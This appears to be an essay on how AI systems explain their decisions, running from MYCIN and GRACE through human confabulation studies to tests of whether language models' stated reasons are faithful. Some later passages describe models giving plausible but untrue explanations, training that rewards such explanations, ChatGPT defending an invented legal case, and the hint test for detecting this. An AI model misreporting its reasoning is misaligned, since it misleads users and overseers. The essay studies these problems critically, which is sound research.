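Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University wrote MYCIN in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. The program applied several hundred rules of the form "if these findings hold, conclude this", most of them from medical experts. When it asked for a test result, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again showed the rule that depended on the first rule's conclusion. The doctor could also type HOW to see which rules had led to a conclusion.

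MYCIN's explanations were accurate because the program printed the same rules that it applied. But it didn't contain the reasons behind some of them. One rule was not to give tetracycline to children under eight. William Clancey, who tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, pointed out in 1983 that nothing in the program showed why this rule was sound. Tetracycline binds to calcium in growing teeth and bones, and can stain the teeth permanently. MYCIN could give good advice without this information, so nobody had included it.

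A doctor who knows that the drug stains teeth can decide to accept the staining when a child's life is in danger and no other drug will work, but someone who knows only the rule cannot tell when to break it. The missing justification is partly chemistry and partly a judgement that stained teeth are worth avoiding.

William Swartout thought that such justifications disappear while people are programming. A programmer knows why each step is there, but the finished code contains only the steps. In his XPLAIN system, also from 1983, one program therefore wrote another and kept a record of how it had done so. Swartout gave it a set of medical facts, mostly about what causes what, and a set of general principles for treating patients. He tried it on digitalis, a heart drug with a toxic dose not far above the useful one. Part of the design went roughly like this:

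1. XPLAIN divided the goal of giving digitalis safely into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate poisoning.
2. For that goal it had a principle: if a finding makes a dangerous change more likely, and the drug does too, lower the dose when the finding is present.
3. It searched the medical facts for findings that fitted. A high level of calcium in the blood did, because calcium and digitalis both make heart muscle more likely to fire on its own, which can lead to a fatal rhythm.
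4. It wrote a step that lowered the dose when calcium was high, and stored the principle and the facts that had led to this step.

When the finished program asked for a patient's calcium level and the doctor asked why, XPLAIN used its record of how the program was built to answer that calcium and digitalis increase the same danger. MYCIN could have printed only a rule connecting high calcium with a lower dose. XPLAIN's answer gives a normative reason because it shows why a lower dose is a good idea. The record also correctly describes how the step got into the program.

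XPLAIN's reasons come from medicine, and Swartout and his sources chose which ones to include. If a doctor asks why she should lower the dose rather than switch to another drug, the system can't explain, because it contains no justification for the principle behind that advice. She too eventually reaches principles she can't justify, but she can revise a principle when she hears a good objection, which XPLAIN had no way to do.

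### Neurons as reasons

Nobody writes the rules of a neural network, so it has no design record of this kind. In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, the philosophers Levin Hornischer and Hannes Leitgeb look for reasons in the network's activations instead. They use a formal theory by Leitgeb that treats reasons for belief a little like physical forces, which have strengths and can be added together.

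The theory starts with a set of possible situations, called worlds. For a bank these could be past loan applications with known outcomes. A proposition, such as "the applicant defaulted", is the set of worlds in which it is true. A reason is a list of numbers, one for each world, that says how strongly it favours that world being the actual one. To update a belief in the light of a reason, one multiplies the probability of each world by *e* to the power of its number, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The strength of the reason for a proposition *A* depends on how much this changes the odds of *A*:

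$$\text{strength} = \frac{1}{2}\,\log\left(\frac{\text{odds of } A \text{ after the update}}{\text{odds of } A \text{ before the update}}\right)$$

The simplest reason for *A* assigns 1 to every world where *A* is true and −1 to every other world. If the worlds start out equally probable, the factor of one half gives this reason a strength of 1.

To apply the theory to a network, a researcher runs the network on every world in the sample and writes down how active a given neuron is each time. That list is the neuron's **reason vector**. Suppose a neuron in the bank's network has these activations for four past applicants:

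| Applicant | Activation | Defaulted | Lives in the bad postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 1 | Yes | No |
| Third | 0 | No | Yes |
| Fourth | −1 | No | No |

If all four are equally probable initially, the odds of default are 1. After the update they are (*e*² + *e*¹) / (*e*⁰ + *e*⁻¹), or about 7.39. Half the natural logarithm of 7.39 is 1, so the neuron is a reason for default with strength 1, and it raises the probability of default from 50% to 88%. The same neuron is also a reason for living in the bad postcode, with a strength of one half, because those odds rise from 1 to (*e*² + *e*⁰) / (*e*¹ + *e*⁻¹), or about 2.72. Allowing one neuron to be a reason for several propositions suits neural networks, whose neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

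Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method's faithfulness by changing activations and observing the output. They first used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For each image, they found the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against the correct digit and pushed their activations far in the opposite direction. The network then misclassified every image except some of the digit 1. Making the network output a particular digit that was not in the image was harder, and worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits.

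They also tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They pushed the five neurons that contributed most to the model's answer and reset the five that counted most against it to their average values. This reversed 97.9% of the model's correct "positive" answers and 98.6% of its correct "negative" ones. The pushes were large, so a useful comparison would be to push other neurons equally hard and see how often the answer changed.

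The strength of a network's reasons can also guide its training. A digit-recognition network trained both to answer correctly and to have strong reasons for its answers was harder to fool with deliberately distorted images. At one level of distortion, it got 44.6% right, compared with 27.1% for a network with ordinary training.

Hornischer and Leitgeb describe having a reason as a propositional attitude, a state like believing or hoping that something is so. Their calculation requires much less. In the loan example, the neuron supports the proposition that the applicant lives in the bad postcode, but the bank already has her address, and neither the bank nor its network is working out where she lives. How strongly a neuron supports a proposition also depends on the researcher's sample. A neuron that responds to snow will strongly support "this is a wolf" if most wolves in the sample are standing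 in snow, and will support it less strongly if the researcher adds wolves on grass, even though the network hasn't changed.

The reason vector therefore shows what somebody who knew the sample could take a neuron's activation as evidence for. "Reason" here means evidential support, which is found in the subject matter as the researcher has sampled it, and the researcher is the one who updates on that evidence. The interventions show only that these neurons also have a causal role, so Graff's objection about normative attitudes still applies.

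### Agents that store beliefs and desires

A designer can avoid searching for reasons by building a system that acts on explicit ones. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, works with a long-established type of software agent that stores beliefs, desires and intentions as separate pieces of data. The programmer arranges the agent's goals and the ways of achieving them in a tree. The agent's explanations cite beliefs, desires and **valuings** (preferences for one option over another), which earlier research found people also cite when explaining their choices.

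Winikoff's example is an agent that wants coffee. It has three options:

- Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's.
- Coffee from Ann's office is free and decent, but Ann has to be in.
- Shop coffee is good but expensive, and requires money.

Suppose the agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and makes coffee. It could have borrowed a colleague's card, and it has money for shop coffee, but it can't get Ann's coffee because she is out. If someone asks why it got its own card, the program goes up the tree from that action and collects six items. The desire was to get kitchen coffee. The beliefs were that the agent had its own card, that a staff card was available, and that Ann was not in her office. The valuings were that the agent preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

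People often want to know why someone did one thing *instead of* another. When asked why the agent got its own card instead of a colleague's, the program drops everything the two options have in common, leaving only that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

The agent used the beliefs and desires that appear in these explanations. Its stored belief that Ann was out removed her coffee from the options, and with a different belief it might have gone to her office. This is close to what Davidson calls a primary reason, a favourable attitude combined with a belief. Accidents like the climber's are also unlikely, because the stored belief affects the action only through the procedure that checks whether an option is open.

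The valuings are less secure because the program infers them from the agent's choices. If the agent chose kitchen coffee when shop coffee was available, the program concludes that it preferred kitchen coffee. The explanation would still include this preference if the code had taken the first open option on a list or picked one at random. A valuing therefore only restates the choice unless programmers add information about the values that each option serves, which Winikoff notes they can do. The agent can then cite, say, the lower price.

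The agent explains its actions by citing its own states, but the programmer decided which goals it could have and which facts would matter. If a colleague says the shop is giving coffee away today, the agent can take this into account only if its tree includes prices.

### GRACE

GRACE goes further by building normative reasons into the system itself. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) argue that most AI agents decide what is useful and what is permissible in a single opaque calculation. GRACE separates these decisions. A Moral Module works out which types of action are permissible. A Decision-Making Module, which can contain a language model or almost any other agent, picks a useful action of a permitted type, and a Guard checks the action before the system carries it out. A person or committee called the Moral Advisor corrects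 the system from outside.

The Moral Module uses a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty, in which a reason is the "if" part of a rule that holds unless a stronger rule defeats it. The module needs a list of the kinds of fact that can be reasons, a set of rules connecting those facts with types of action, and a full or partial ranking of the rules. Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant that starts with a rule to protect sensitive information and a higher-ranked rule to follow the patient's explicit wishes.

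A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself.

1. The Moral Module finds one relevant fact, that the message contains the patient's location, which is sensitive. Only the privacy rule applies, so the module permits only actions that protect the location.
2. The Decision-Making Module cannot call for help without giving the location away, so it does nothing. The Guard sees no breach of privacy and lets this pass.
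3. The Moral Advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the danger, because harm was foreseeable.
4. The Moral Module adds a third rule, to report foreseeable harm, and ranks it above the privacy rule, which was the only rule that had applied.

Later a message arrives with the same content and a request not to intervene. All three rules now apply. The rule about harm defeats the privacy rule, but nobody has ranked it against the rule about wishes. The Moral Module therefore permits the assistant either to report the danger or to respect the request. In the example, the Decision-Making Module selects reporting because it best fits its goal of providing good therapy. The Guard then checks that the number to be called is an emergency number.

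GRACE can truthfully explain that breaching the patient's privacy was permissible because harm was foreseeable, and foreseeable harm outweighs privacy. The Moral Module derived the permission from this fact and this rule. It did not need a further premise that the rule was a good one, so it avoids Lewis Carroll's regress, much as a person does by just drawing the conclusion.

But the explicit reasons didn't settle the hardest question in the example, which was whether to override the patient's wish. The Decision-Making Module did, and if this module is a neural network, its choice is as opaque as any other neural network's. The Moral Advisor could settle the question explicitly by ranking the two rules, though presumably only after somebody had noticed that a ranking was missing. The explanation also depends on how the system interprets the message. If it took "this exam is killing me" as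 a sign of foreseeable harm, it would accurately report the reason it used, but that reason would be false.

The reasons in GRACE come from the designers at first and then increasingly from the Moral Advisor. Jahn and colleagues treat the system *as if* it were a moral agent, without claiming that it is one. It changes its rules after a challenge, which looks a bit like answerability, but it does not judge whether the challenge is a good one. Jahn and colleagues allow that the inner agent might one day contest a rule, but the Moral Advisor always has the final say. They have built two prototypes, one of which works with language models, but have not yet tested the full design, including how good its justifications are with real human advisers.

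### Machine-checked proofs

All these designs give up something to make their reasons explicit, since people have to choose the rules, the tree or the sample. In mathematics, a proof can instead justify a result produced by an entirely opaque process.

A good recent example involves a logic problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on *n* variables, each of which can be true or false. Each condition specifies values for three variables, and at least one of the three must have its specified value. The task is to determine whether some combination of values satisfies every condition. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which no method is fundamentally faster: for some constant *c* greater than zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

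On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains that the proof gives a method whose running time depends mainly on this factor:

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n \,/\, \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

As *n* grows, log log *n* divided by the square root of log *n* shrinks towards zero. The exponent therefore eventually falls below *cn*, whatever constant *c* a defender of the hypothesis chooses. Anthropic announced its own refutation the same day.

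OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small part of Lean called the kernel does the checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel uses basic logical axioms to make sure that a proof has no gaps. The kernel uses no information about how anyone found the proof, so the proof would be just as good if the model had followed a bad analogy and hit on the right construction by luck.

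Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, and the bank cites the applicant's debts to justify the refusal. Like a proof, this reason is independent of what caused the output, but it misleads people about whom the model will refuse next. A proof doesn't mislead in this way, because it supports only its own theorem, and the next theorem will need a separate proof. A proof's starting points are also much less open to dispute than a claim about what is fair to borrowers.

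The reasons in a proof are part of its subject matter. They are normative reasons to believe that the hypothesis is false, and they would be even if nobody had ever believed this because of them.

This is a problem for the strong claim that a system without a second-order perspective cannot give any kind of explanation. OpenAI's proof is not a clear counterexample, because a model that can find such a proof might be monitoring its own work in some way. Ordinary programs that check whether a logical formula can be satisfied are a clearer case. No values satisfy "(x or y) and (not-x or y) and not-y", because the first two conditions require y to be true whatever x is, and the third requires it to be false. These programs can print proofs of this sort, and nobody thinks that they examine their own thinking. If a justification counts as an explanation, and "second-order" means self-monitoring,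 the strong claim is false.

A proof in a dead mathematician's notebook still justifies its theorem, although its author can no longer explain or defend it. A program's output could likewise justify its result, even if, as a defender of the strong form might say, the program only prints symbols that people then use to explain why the formula fails. The defender could still insist that explaining is something one does for a listener who may ask questions. The strong form would then be a claim about answerability, and much more plausible.

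OpenAI gives the defender some support in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, where it calls its manuscripts a form of "raw research data" that experts still have to convert into understanding. Some of that work began within days, when Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs. Computational Complexity recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the result. Fortnow also explains that many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on the hypothesis, but its failure does not make them false. He adds that the new method gives no faster way of planning a travelling salesman's route, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Readers need to know these things to understand the result, and a checked proof does not supply them.

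A proof can also be right without showing why its theorem is true. In 1998 Thomas Hales proved Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres by using a computer to compare the possible arrangements. Nautilus' *The Elegance of a Stupid Question* reports that such brute-force proofs disappoint mathematicians looking for ideas they can use elsewhere, though Hales's proof eventually led to some.

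With the longest proofs, people may have no access to the reasons. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It takes up about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. Mathematicians have good reason to believe the theorem, because Lean's kernel accepted the proof and programmers have written several independent versions of the kernel to guard against bugs. This might satisfy Sellars, since a mathematician can justify her belief by citing the checker's reliability. But that is a reason to trust Lean, and it has nothing to do with the zeros of the zeta function, the subject of the hypothesis. Even with shorter proofs, trust can come before understanding. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that an AI solution to a problem he had left open in 2016 is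 correct, partly because it has a Lean version, but he expects to need some time to digest it.

Impagliazzo told AFP (*Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026) that he would have much preferred the discoverer to be a human who could explain their thought process, which he thinks is often worth more than the solution. He, Paturi and Ryan Williams, who are organising a review of the proof, asked OpenAI for all its raw data, and the company agreed to publish it, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

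Impagliazzo wants a discoverer's motivating reasons, such as why one approach looked promising and another did not. A model can write an account of these too. When Anthropic published an earlier result of Claude's on the zeta function in August 2026, it put the proof in a paper and Claude's explanation of how it reached the result in a separate appendix. The company says that 650 ideas failed before a second attempt, in which about 60 copies of the model worked for a day and a half. Lean can check a proof regardless of how it was found, but it cannot check whether Claude's account of how it found the proof is true.

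## Studies of people: the reasons they state and the explanations they want

Psychologists test the reasons people state by controlling something that influences a decision, then asking people why they decided as they did. People often leave out the real influence and cite something else. Kornblith relies on these findings to question whether reflection makes beliefs more reliable. Other philosophers use them to argue that we should not expect better explanations from machines than from people.

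### Stockings and detergent

The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 article by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. In one study, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked why they had chosen a pair, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered when asked directly, usually with a worried look. The researchers found the position effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments.

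In a study that went more as planned, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later named a detergent, among other things. Memorising a related pair doubled the frequency of answers such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

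Nisbett and Wilson also described some of the experiments to people who had not taken part, and asked them to predict what would influence a participant. The predictions closely matched the participants' own mistaken reports. This suggests that the participants had worked out what would plausibly lead someone to such a decision, as an outsider would, rather than remembering how they decided. If so, they lacked **privileged access** to the influence, meaning information about oneself that an outside observer does not have. Their answers were **confabulation**, sincere-sounding explanation that someone invents after the fact without access to the real cause. On this theory people are still often right, because the plausible cause is often the real one. A driver who says she stopped because the light changed is probably correct.

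Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several limits. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The word pairs may also have been only one of several causes. For example, a student might not have thought of Tide without both the pair "ocean-moon" and her mother's use of the detergent.

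*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stockings, objects that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that introspection is about the process. The distinction matters for motivating reasons. Suppose a shopper works from left to right and the last pair strikes her as the sheerest. The pair's position caused that impression, but she did not treat position as a point in its favour. Her motivating reason was that the pair looked sheerest, and she can report this correctly without knowing what caused the impression. If instead she picked a pair and thought of sheerness only when the interviewer asked, she was confabulating. The study cannot distinguish these cases because nobody recorded what the shoppers were thinking as they chose.

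A person's stated reason can be true and still leave out something important. A loan officer who judges files more harshly at the end of the day may say truthfully that an applicant's debts looked too high. The applicant would also want to know that the same debts would have looked lower to the officer earlier in the day.

### Swapped photographs

The stocking study showed that position influenced shoppers as a group, but not which shoppers it influenced, since some would have chosen the right-hand pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individual cases. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then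 asked why they had chosen it.

Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Including those they claimed afterwards to have noticed, the figure was at most 26%. They noticed more when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Johansson and colleagues call the effect **choice blindness**. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which had become famous without leading to a research programme.

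Raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped found the reasons for the swapped ones just as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons for real choices. Some of these reasons could not have led to the original choice, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman praised the other woman's dark hair. But other people cited a smile while holding a photograph of someone who looked solemn, so they had kept some memory of the face they chose even though they accepted the wrong photograph.

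Participants may also have noticed the swap but been too polite or puzzled to mention it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tests this in two experiments with 64 people. They chose between pictures on a computer, which swapped eight of their choices. Meanwhile, the researchers measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Participants later identified swaps they hadn't mentioned at the time. Their pupils also widened more after swaps, whether or not they had reported them.

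This is good evidence that the 2005 figures understate how much people notice, but weaker evidence that they notice nearly everything. A wider pupil shows that a person registered the mismatch, but they may not have been aware of it. In the first experiment, only 11 people provided pupil data for swaps that they reported neither at the time nor later. Johansson, Hall and Parnamets also found in an online experiment that people who had been told to look out for false choices still accepted choices they had not made.

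The criticism is a better defense of the participants' self-knowledge than of the reasons they give their listeners. A participant who notices the swap and praises the dark hair anyway knows her own mind, but she is still giving reasons that were not hers.

### Whether people are as opaque as machines

Zerilli and the philosopher Cameron Buckner use findings like these to defend machines. People often do not know what caused their decisions and offer plausible reasons afterwards, which others usually accept. They argue that demanding an accurate account of causes from a machine is therefore a double standard, and that plausible reasons should be enough from both people and machines. Buckner cites the swapped photographs and concludes that an unbiased assessor would rate people and neural networks about equally transparent.

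One could accept the comparison and conclude instead that people who make important decisions should also have to do better. Institutions already act on this assumption by making judges write down their reasons and letting other judges review them.

Peters disputes the comparison between people and machines in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. The experiments show at most that people are often mistaken about their reasons, so there are still many cases in which a person's decision is more transparent than a machine's. More importantly, people who state a reason commit themselves to it. If a recruiter says she rejected someone for lack of experience and then hires someone with even less, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. Most people try to avoid this, so a stated reason can help cause later decisions even if it played no part in the original one.

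Peters finds support in later work on choice blindness. When participants saw the same faces again, they tended to choose the one they had given reasons for, even though they had originally rejected it. In another experiment, some of the same researchers misled people about how they had rated a political statement. Many accepted the false rating as their own, and the change in their views persisted a week later, especially among those who had argued for that rating.

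An explanation tool does not change the model it describes. Peters imagines a model that, like Zerilli's, predicts reoffending, and a tool that cites a prisoner's age when the model used his ethnicity. A person who gave age as her reason would tend to start relying on age, but the model will keep using ethnicity, so the tool's report will be wrong about the next prisoner too, until a programmer notices. Engineers can't easily fix this by making the model follow the tool's explanations, because the tool's simple rules would then determine the decisions and the more complex model would be pointless.

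The reply is convincing about future decisions, but it does not make the original explanation true. Suppose a loan officer refuses a man because she dislikes his brother, tells him the reason is his debts, and from then on applies the same debt limit to everyone. Later applicants can predict her decisions, but the explanation she gave the man is still false. Similarly, participants in the follow-up experiments became consistent with a choice they had never made. Peters also knows of no study that directly compares how well people's reasons and tools' explanations predict later decisions, so the size of the human advantage is unknown.

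### Models that can read their own explanations

Peters was writing in 2022, before ChatGPT, about tools that, like LIME and SHAP, are separate from the model they explain. When a language model explains its own answer, the explanation can also influence its later decisions, which LIME and SHAP explanations can't do. If the model refuses a loan and writes that the debt ratio was above 40%, that sentence stays in the conversation and can make the model more likely to apply the same limit to the next file the bank pastes in.

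This effect usually ends with the conversation, however. A new conversation starts without the model's explanation unless the bank's software carries it over, whereas the officer remembers her commitments. A bank that handles each application in a separate conversation would therefore get no consistency this way. It could copy each explanation into the next conversation or train the model on its past explanations, but then the bank would be doing much of the regulating.

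Consistency with earlier text can also do harm. ChatGPT defended the invented case in *Mata v. Avianca* at least partly because the case was already in the conversation. A person who regulates herself well sometimes has to drop a bad reason she has given, and a tendency to stay consistent with what came before makes that harder.

Planting an explanation that a model never wrote is not enough to test whether the model is committed to the reasons it gives or is only continuing the text. If it followed the planted reason as faithfully as its own, it would seem to be responding to the text and not to a commitment it had made. But the participants with the swapped photographs also went along with choices that someone else had planted, and Peters counts their later consistency as self-regulation. The test would also need a step such as objecting to the planted reason, to see whether the model defends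 it, withdraws it or points out that it never gave it.

### What people want to hear about a self-driving car

The equal-opacity argument assumes that people are content with plausible reasons. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested which explanations people prefer for what a machine does. They made 14 short animations of traffic, each with one blue car whose behavior was to be explained. In one, the car turns right and stops for pedestrians at a crossing.

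First, 54 people each watched seven of the animations and wrote several accounts of what the blue car did. One prompt asked them simply to describe its actions. The other three asked for different kinds of explanation:

- why the car took these actions over others to reach its goal (purpose);
- how the scene influenced the car (mechanism);
- what changes to the scene would have made it act differently (counterfactual).

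Then 382 other people rated 986 of these explanations, which did not include the plain descriptions. They rated the purpose and mechanism explanations almost equally, and both slightly but reliably better than the counterfactual ones. But many explanations mixed the kinds, so the researchers also asked raters how far each one referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions. These ratings best predicted how good and how trustworthy an explanation seemed, whichever prompt had produced it. Even among the plain descriptions, 38% contained phrases about purpose, such as stopping "to let" someone cross.

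Half the writers believed they were explaining a self-driving car, and the other half were told only that it was a car. This made no detectable difference to how purposeful or good their explanations seemed. However, the questions every rater answered about quality and trust described the car as self-driving, so the study does not show whether raters would have judged explanations of a human driver differently.

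Raters judged whether an explanation was satisfying, complete and detailed enough. They could not judge its accuracy, because the blue car was an animation with no driving software behind it. The study therefore shows that people like explanations in terms of purpose. This can guide design, but it is also a reason for caution, because a fluent story about a car's intentions would probably please passengers even if nothing in the car corresponded to it. The purpose may also be someone else's, since engineers who make a car stop at crossings do so to protect pedestrians.

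The preference may not carry over to loans. Gyevnar and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which people preferred counterfactual explanations of much simpler systems. One system judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit, and people found it more satisfying to hear that three drinks would have been legal than that five drinks had put someone over. A credit score looks more like the alcohol test than like a car in traffic, and an applicant can use the information that a lower debt ratio would have been enough.

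### The ten-euro phone contract

European law gives people a right to some of this information, whatever they prefer. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman known in the case as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month, on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court that had to enforce this ruling asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company had to tell her.

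The CJEU ruled in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. If the company thinks the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to a court or the data protection authority, which will decide how much she can see. A national law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

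CK was owed mainly an account of a procedure, with some causal explanation of her own result. The word "actually" rules out a respectable reason that a bank might pick afterwards, such as an applicant's debts when the model had ignored them. It also sets a stricter standard than the equal-opacity argument would, since a plausible reason would not be enough if it had played no part in the assessment.

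The ruling does not require a justification. If it applied to the bank whose model scores debt ratio, postcode and time in job, the bank would have to tell the refused applicant that it used her postcode and how. It might add that she would have passed with a debt ratio of 40%, but it would not have to defend the use of postcodes. The court ties the word "principles" to how the company used her data, so the word more likely means the rules of the procedure than the standards that make a scoring method fair. Still, the court wants her to be able to challenge the decision, and the causal account gives her something to challenge. She can then demand a justification under other rules, such as discrimination law.

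### Whether people have a right to an explanation

Karlan and Kugelberg oppose a general right to an explanation. According to MINT, they accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes and want a more precise account of when they do. Their three complaints could all arise in the loan applicant's case. If the bank has the wrong figure for her debts, she can have it corrected by seeing her data, so an explanation of the model is unnecessary. If the model is a large neural network, it may be unfeasible to give an account that is both accurate and short enough for her to follow. If she objects to any use of postcodes, an explanation of her own score is badly targeted, because she needs a ban on using them.

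The last complaint is less damaging than it looks, because she can ask for a ban on postcodes only if somebody has told her, or a regulator, that the bank uses them. But a public list of the model's inputs might provide that information just as well as a personal explanation.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that a concern for good outcomes supports requiring explanations, because people usually make the final decision and they use accurate systems badly. His opponents share that concern but hold that an opaque system is acceptable if it is accurate enough. In one experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with help from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they mostly stuck to their own answers when it disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters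 put in less effort and did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate.

Buijsman's case would be stronger if explanations made people rely less on wrong answers, but the evidence is mixed. In most studies, showing people feature weights or counterfactuals has made little or no difference. Buijsman answers that these tools did not help people predict the systems' outputs either, so they probably failed to explain anything. That is reasonable, though every failure could easily be dismissed in this way. In a few studies, explanations designed for a particular task did reduce people's reliance on wrong answers.

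The argument that people need explanations to contest decisions is stronger. Someone can accept every fact in her file and still think the bank reasoned badly from them, but she can't say where it went wrong unless someone tells her how it reasoned. Buijsman adds that people need explanations to plan their lives and speak up for themselves, even if explanations would not improve the outcomes.

Buijsman concludes that opaque models can still be used for important decisions, because only the final decision has to be explainable. In one of his examples, an insurance company lets a system pay claims that score highly enough. An employee examines all the others without help from the system, and can explain each rejection. A bank could do the same with loans. Buijsman is closer to Karlan and Kugelberg here than the papers' titles suggest, since neither side wants an explanation of every model.

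Under this arrangement people give the reasons again, so Nisbett and Wilson's doubts apply to it. A loan officer who knows that the model did not approve a file may look harder for faults in it, then sincerely cite the debts she found. Buijsman accepts that people explain themselves imperfectly, but thinks that others can still judge the reasons they give. An applicant can argue with the officer about debts. But if a neighbour's loan was approved automatically because of a better postcode, the officer cannot explain why only the applicant's file needed an officer's review.

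## Behavioural experiments: whether language models' stated reasons match what moves them

Researchers can test a language model's stated reason for an answer by running the same model on two versions of a prompt, seeing whether the answer changes, and comparing the result with that reason. Nisbett and Wilson could not do this with a shopper, because they could not rerun her original choice with the stockings in a different order. If one well-known argument is right, such tests are unnecessary because no model could explain its own answers.

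### Sarkar's argument that models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, considers what happens when a model has produced an answer and someone asks why. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The model produces the explanation in the same way as it produced the answer, by predicting one token after another. Explaining is "simply another execution of the language model".
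2. A real explanation would have to refer to what produced the answer, such as the training data, the model's internal settings or its activations.
3. The model cannot consult this information while it writes the explanation.
4. So the explanation cannot be a grounded account of how the model reached the answer.

Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation", a text that looks like an explanation but comes from outside the process it describes. Sarkar argues that asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, but the explanation is still predicted text. Sarkar wants chatbots to warn people that chatbots cannot explain their own behaviour, and then to offer arguments for and against the answer.

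The argument depends on the claim that the model cannot consult the relevant information, which Sarkar introduces with an "if" and hardly defends. Suppose a bank's language model has refused a loan and the applicant asks why. The model can draw on three things:

- **The earlier text.** This contains her file, the word "refuse" and her question. An outsider can read it too, so an explanation that draws on nothing else is no better than an outsider's guess.
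- **Any chain of thought.** If the model wrote one before answering, and the software has kept it in the conversation, the model can repeat or summarise it.
- **Activations for the earlier text.** In a language model of the usual design, the activations for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The applicant's question comes at the end, so it leaves the activations for her file unchanged, and the software either keeps them or computes the same ones again. They include activations that led to "refuse".

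The second run therefore includes most of the first. If the model worked out that her postcode was a bad sign, that result may still be available when it writes the explanation. Sarkar is right about some of the information, because a model cannot look up its training data or read its own settings, and whatever its last layer computed just before "refuse" survives only in that word.

A model with access to its activations also may not use them. Developers reward models for explanations that people find good, and a plausible explanation can earn the reward as easily as a true one. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that the usual training gives models an incentive even to write accurate chains of thought, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* So Sarkar has good grounds for saying that nothing guarantees a true explanation,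 but not for saying that a model cannot give one.

Sarkar's standard is also too strict when applied to reasons, and Sarkar accepts that people's explanations of their behaviour rarely describe mechanisms. If the postcode made the difference, "I refused you because of your postcode" is true even though it mentions no activations. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, repeat Sarkar's argument but conclude only that self-explanations are "questionably faithful". **Faithfulness** is the degree to which a stated explanation matches what influenced the output, and researchers can measure it.

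### Planting a hint

The most common measurement is the hint test:

1. The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question and records the answer.
2. She asks again with a cue that favours a particular option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A.
3. If the model switches to A, she concludes that the cue influenced it.
4. She checks whether the explanation or the chain of thought mentions the cue.

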